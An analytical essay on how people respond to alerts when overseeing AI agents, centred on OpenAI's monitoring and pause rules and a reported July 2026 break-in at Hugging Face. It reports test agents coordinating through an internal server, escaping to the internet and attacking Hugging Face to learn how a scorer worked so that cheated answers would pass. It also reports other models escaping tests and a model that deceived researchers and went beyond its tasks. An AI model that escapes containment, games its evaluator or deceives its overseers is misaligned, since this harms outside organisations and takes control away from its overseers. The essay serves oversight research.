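How often people give up on a session is the closest thing to a measure of their wrong refusals. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each user's knowledge of the task. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices abandoned it, with the task failed and no code written, 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. These comparisons control for the type and estimated value of the work.

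At least 80 per cent of troubled sessions led by people with intermediate knowledge or more ended in at least partial success, against 60 per cent of those led by novices. Better direction might therefore have saved some of the sessions that novices abandoned, though some novices were probably right to stop, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may only make things worse. The novices more likely gave up because they couldn't tell a recoverable mistake from a hopeless one, a problem of discrimination, than because they feared blame, for which there is no evidence in the data.

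Organisations could measure how often their reviewers approve harmful actions and how often they refuse safe ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long reviewers take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one, and testing them with planted errors. If reviewers approve the planted errors, the agent is more autonomous than the organisation's policy says. The test should also include safe commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes a folder of temporary files. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

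## Monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies also run their own agents in training and in tests. There are far too many for a person to approve each command as a Claude Code user might. Software monitors these agents, and people see only what it flags. Someone then has to decide whether the flagged behavior is serious enough to stop the work.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a chain that begins with detectors inspecting a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to a series of AI investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four such automated layers before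 the human response.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Executives who are also responsible for the company's revenue therefore decide on releases, and the risk specialists only advise them.

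OpenAI wrote in its August post on pacing that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The post doesn't include figures for how many alerts reach a person, how many people are on call or how often they pause something, so outsiders can't tell how hard it is for people to handle the alerts. For example, a company might run a million agent sessions, 10 of which involve a serious violation. If the automated layers catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag one harmless session in 10,000, people receive about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false. A responder who stops a run only when a violation is more likely than not would dismiss every alert unless further investigation turned up stronger evidence.

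The responder's incentives may make this worse. Halting a run loses time and money immediately, and everyone working on it notices. A missed warning may not surface for weeks, if at all, and someone must then trace it to the person who dismissed it. Suppose that missing a violation carries 20 times the penalty of a needless stop, but only one miss in five is traced. The effective penalty for a miss is then only 4 times that of a needless stop, so by the formula for undiscovered errors, the responder's threshold for stopping the run rises from about 5 per cent to 20. The responder would therefore let the run continue after an alert with a 10 per cent chance of being real, even though it should be stopped.

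### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which may have been unsolvable. They had no direct internet access but could download software through an internal server running Artifactory. They used this server as a message board, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

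METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents could already produce answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as genuine.

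Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that people at the company had seen parts of the problem much earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance had still not reached the leaders of incident response in early July |
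| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using the server as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, fixed several flaws and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
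| 19 to 20 July | An alert showed unusual activity on internal systems, and stolen credentials matched Hugging Face's | Stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, so about a week passed before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Even then, the alert came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems, which had played no part in the break-in. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation and would probably have made the connection eventually.

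OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would be an improvement, since its monitoring of models' reasoning had not covered every test in which models used tools. But an alert had already worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The people who received it correctly traced it to its source, then made the mistake of letting the test continue.

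The report doesn't explain that decision. Staff may have mistaken a sign of escape for a sign that the test was working, because the alert concerned port sweeping (scanning a network for ways in), which agents in a hacking test might be expected to do. They may not have known what another team had seen in May. Similarly, nobody told the *Gettysburg*'s new watch about the faulty identification equipment. Staff may also have feared being blamed for a needless stop, but there is no direct evidence of this.

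The response on 5 July was more decisive, perhaps because the server had stopped working and the damage was obvious. The responders treated the incident largely as a security flaw, repaired the server and reported the vulnerability to its developer. They did not change the agents' tendency to look for such flaws. Within a day of restarting, agents had found another way onto the internet.

METR and Redwood couldn't judge how much of this was reasonable, because OpenAI had asked them to review only events from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore covers what the agents did during the attack, but not the advice of 27 June or the human decisions before the attack, such as restarting the tests after the repairs. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and accepts that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

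### Making the pause the default

The 30-minute rule is OpenAI's most interesting change because it reverses the burden of proof. In June, the test continued unless someone decided that the evidence justified stopping it, whereas now the work is supposed to stop unless someone can "conclusively" show that the alert is false. If that means 95 per cent certainty, staff would pause whenever the chance of a real violation was above 5 per cent, as if a missed violation were 19 times as bad as a needless pause. In the example with 109 alerts, they would pause for every alert they couldn't clear in time.

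In principle, the rule also gives staff some protection. Someone who pauses a run after half an hour of inconclusive checking has followed the procedure, even if the alert turns out to be false, whereas anyone who lets the run continue has to be able to defend that choice. This is process accountability with a stated threshold, although much depends on how strictly managers interpret "conclusively". The research team is also paged, and its members may know best whether strange behaviour is harmless, but they also lose the most from a pause if the run is theirs.

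OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. In June, the test kept running when nobody acted. This change matters if people expect less blame for harm they fail to prevent than for harm they cause.

Stopping a model quickly has also been a technical problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safety measures, describes a mechanism that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The decision is now the slower part, since up to half an hour may pass before an alert and another half-hour before a pause. An hour could be a long time, since in July hundreds of agents adopted within hours one agent's method for getting data out of Hugging Face. OpenAI has removed the human step for one clear violation, so work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model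 in training has reached the internet.

An order to stop also has to reach every copy of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running and shut it down. The company is building tools to find and halt tests according to the type of agent or task.

The technical report includes a promise to clarify who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Presumably this was not clear enough before. An on-call engineer who is unsure whether they may stop an expensive experiment has another reason to let it run.

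After the break-in, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and later resumed the work piece by piece. It also suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. But by then an outside company had suffered real harm, and the incident was public. An ambiguous alert during a valuable run, without press attention, will be a better test of the new rule.

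OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, extends the same reversal to whole training runs. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also admits that a rigorous safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, is still a goal. If developers write such a document before the run, they have to argue about risk before they have used months of computing.

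### More escapes, found within weeks

Other disclosures soon followed OpenAI's of 21 July. By 31 July Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had left a test and broken into three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026; Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, 2026). On 5 August OpenAI revealed that two more of its models had escaped tests, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed an escape of its own. One of the incidents disclosed that day involved a break-in at a real website.

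Four disclosures in about two weeks could mean that the models had suddenly become more capable, that organisations had started looking for misbehaviour, or that they had become more willing to publish what they already knew. OpenAI did search for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face incident, in the records of millions of past training and test sessions. A missed warning can therefore stay hidden until another event gives people a reason to go back through the logs. Comparing companies by the number of escapes they report may also be misleading, because the company that searches hardest will probably find the most.

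In September OpenAI began publishing such findings more regularly, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Regular disclosure makes missed warnings easier to discover, which should make staff more careful about dismissing them. It could also make people reluctant to write down their doubts, unless they are protected much as aviation's reporting programmes protect pilots.

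### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

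The model was shelved even though simple incentives favored keeping it. Shelving it meant an immediate loss, while any harm it might have done was uncertain and in the future. People expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, which is also the kind of work where acting beyond the task does the most damage.

OpenAI gave up less by stopping the release than it may appear, though, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models the week before, and so had new products to sell. The warning was also much harder to dismiss than the alert of 27 June. It came from planned tests of a model that was about to go on sale, and if the release had gone badly, it would have been clear to everyone who had approved it. A missed warning was therefore far more likely to be traced to the people responsible, which in the theoretical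 model lowers the threshold for stopping.

A company can also earn credit for stopping a system. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" calls it a good sign for safety that the company took down a popular internal system for more testing, even though this slowed its own work somewhat. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees that this was good news but thinks it is bad news that anyone finds it remarkable. If employees and the public admire a company for holding a model back, an unnecessary delay carries a smaller penalty.

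It is unclear whether blame for July made OpenAI more cautious in September. The company had already become more cautious in August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI then slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules. By then, the company had also learned that its agents could break out of a test and attack strangers, which alone would justify more caution. The effects of blame and of learning about a danger are just as hard to separate for the Patriot officers who held fire after killing a friendly pilot. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have behaved worse than earlier models, in which case OpenAI could have shelved it without changing its standards.

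People outside the company can't easily judge whether shelving GPT-6.1 was right, because nobody will see how it would have behaved in ordinary use. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. That suggests more work on alignment was worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much harm GPT-6.1 would have done. A company could estimate how often it shelves models needlessly by having a second group judge the test results without knowing the decision, much as a software company could check its rejected code.

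### When a flag concerns a user

Companies also monitor what people write to their models, and the person reviewing flagged content may have to decide whether to call the police. OpenAI decided not to alert police about an account later linked to the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It has since revised its rule for referring users to the police.

The decision was a terrible miss in hindsight, but whether it was a bad decision at the time depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts, two of which belong to people who will attack someone, and have a d′ of 3, which is probably generous for judging intentions from text. If they set the cutoff to catch one of the two attackers on average, they would also refer about 13 harmless people. To catch 90 per cent of attackers, they would have to refer about 430.

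A police visit to someone who was writing fiction, or describing thoughts they would never act on, can do serious harm, and people who fear one may stop confiding in a chatbot or anyone else. That harm falls mainly on the user and the police, and the company will rarely learn that a referral was unnecessary. If it fails to make a necessary referral, however, the failure may become widely known. The blame claim is therefore plausible here. After a public miss, reviewers have good reason to refer cases they would once have left alone, just as American captains had good reason to fire sooner after the attack on the *Stark*.

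A rise in referrals after Tumbler Ridge would not be enough to confirm that reviewers were acting out of fear. The company changed its written rule, so reviewers could be referring more people simply to follow it. The number of flagged accounts could also have grown, or reviewers could have become better at recognising danger. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of accounts reviewed and referred before and after the change, and the share of referrals that police considered justified. That share would fall if reviewers had only lowered their threshold, but it could hold steady or rise if they had become better at recognising danger. The clearest sign of fear would be reviewers referring cases that the new rule doesn't cover.

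### What outsiders ask for

METR wants AI companies to track agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst incidents in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review those investigations, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data. Access to records of human decisions would be just as useful, because the advice of 27 June is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

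Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain events, such as ten or more deaths, a loss of control or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if these happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. The bill's text dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which partly explains this gap.

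European law may have a similar gap. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers believe a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company follows the European rules and a Californian law on frontier AI, while its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

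A shutdown order from a government minister would have made no difference on 27 June, because OpenAI could already stop the test and its staff saw no need to. Regulators could learn more about that kind of failure by asking companies to list every serious alert that reached a person, what the person decided and how long the decision took. The list should include runs that staff paused for no good reason.
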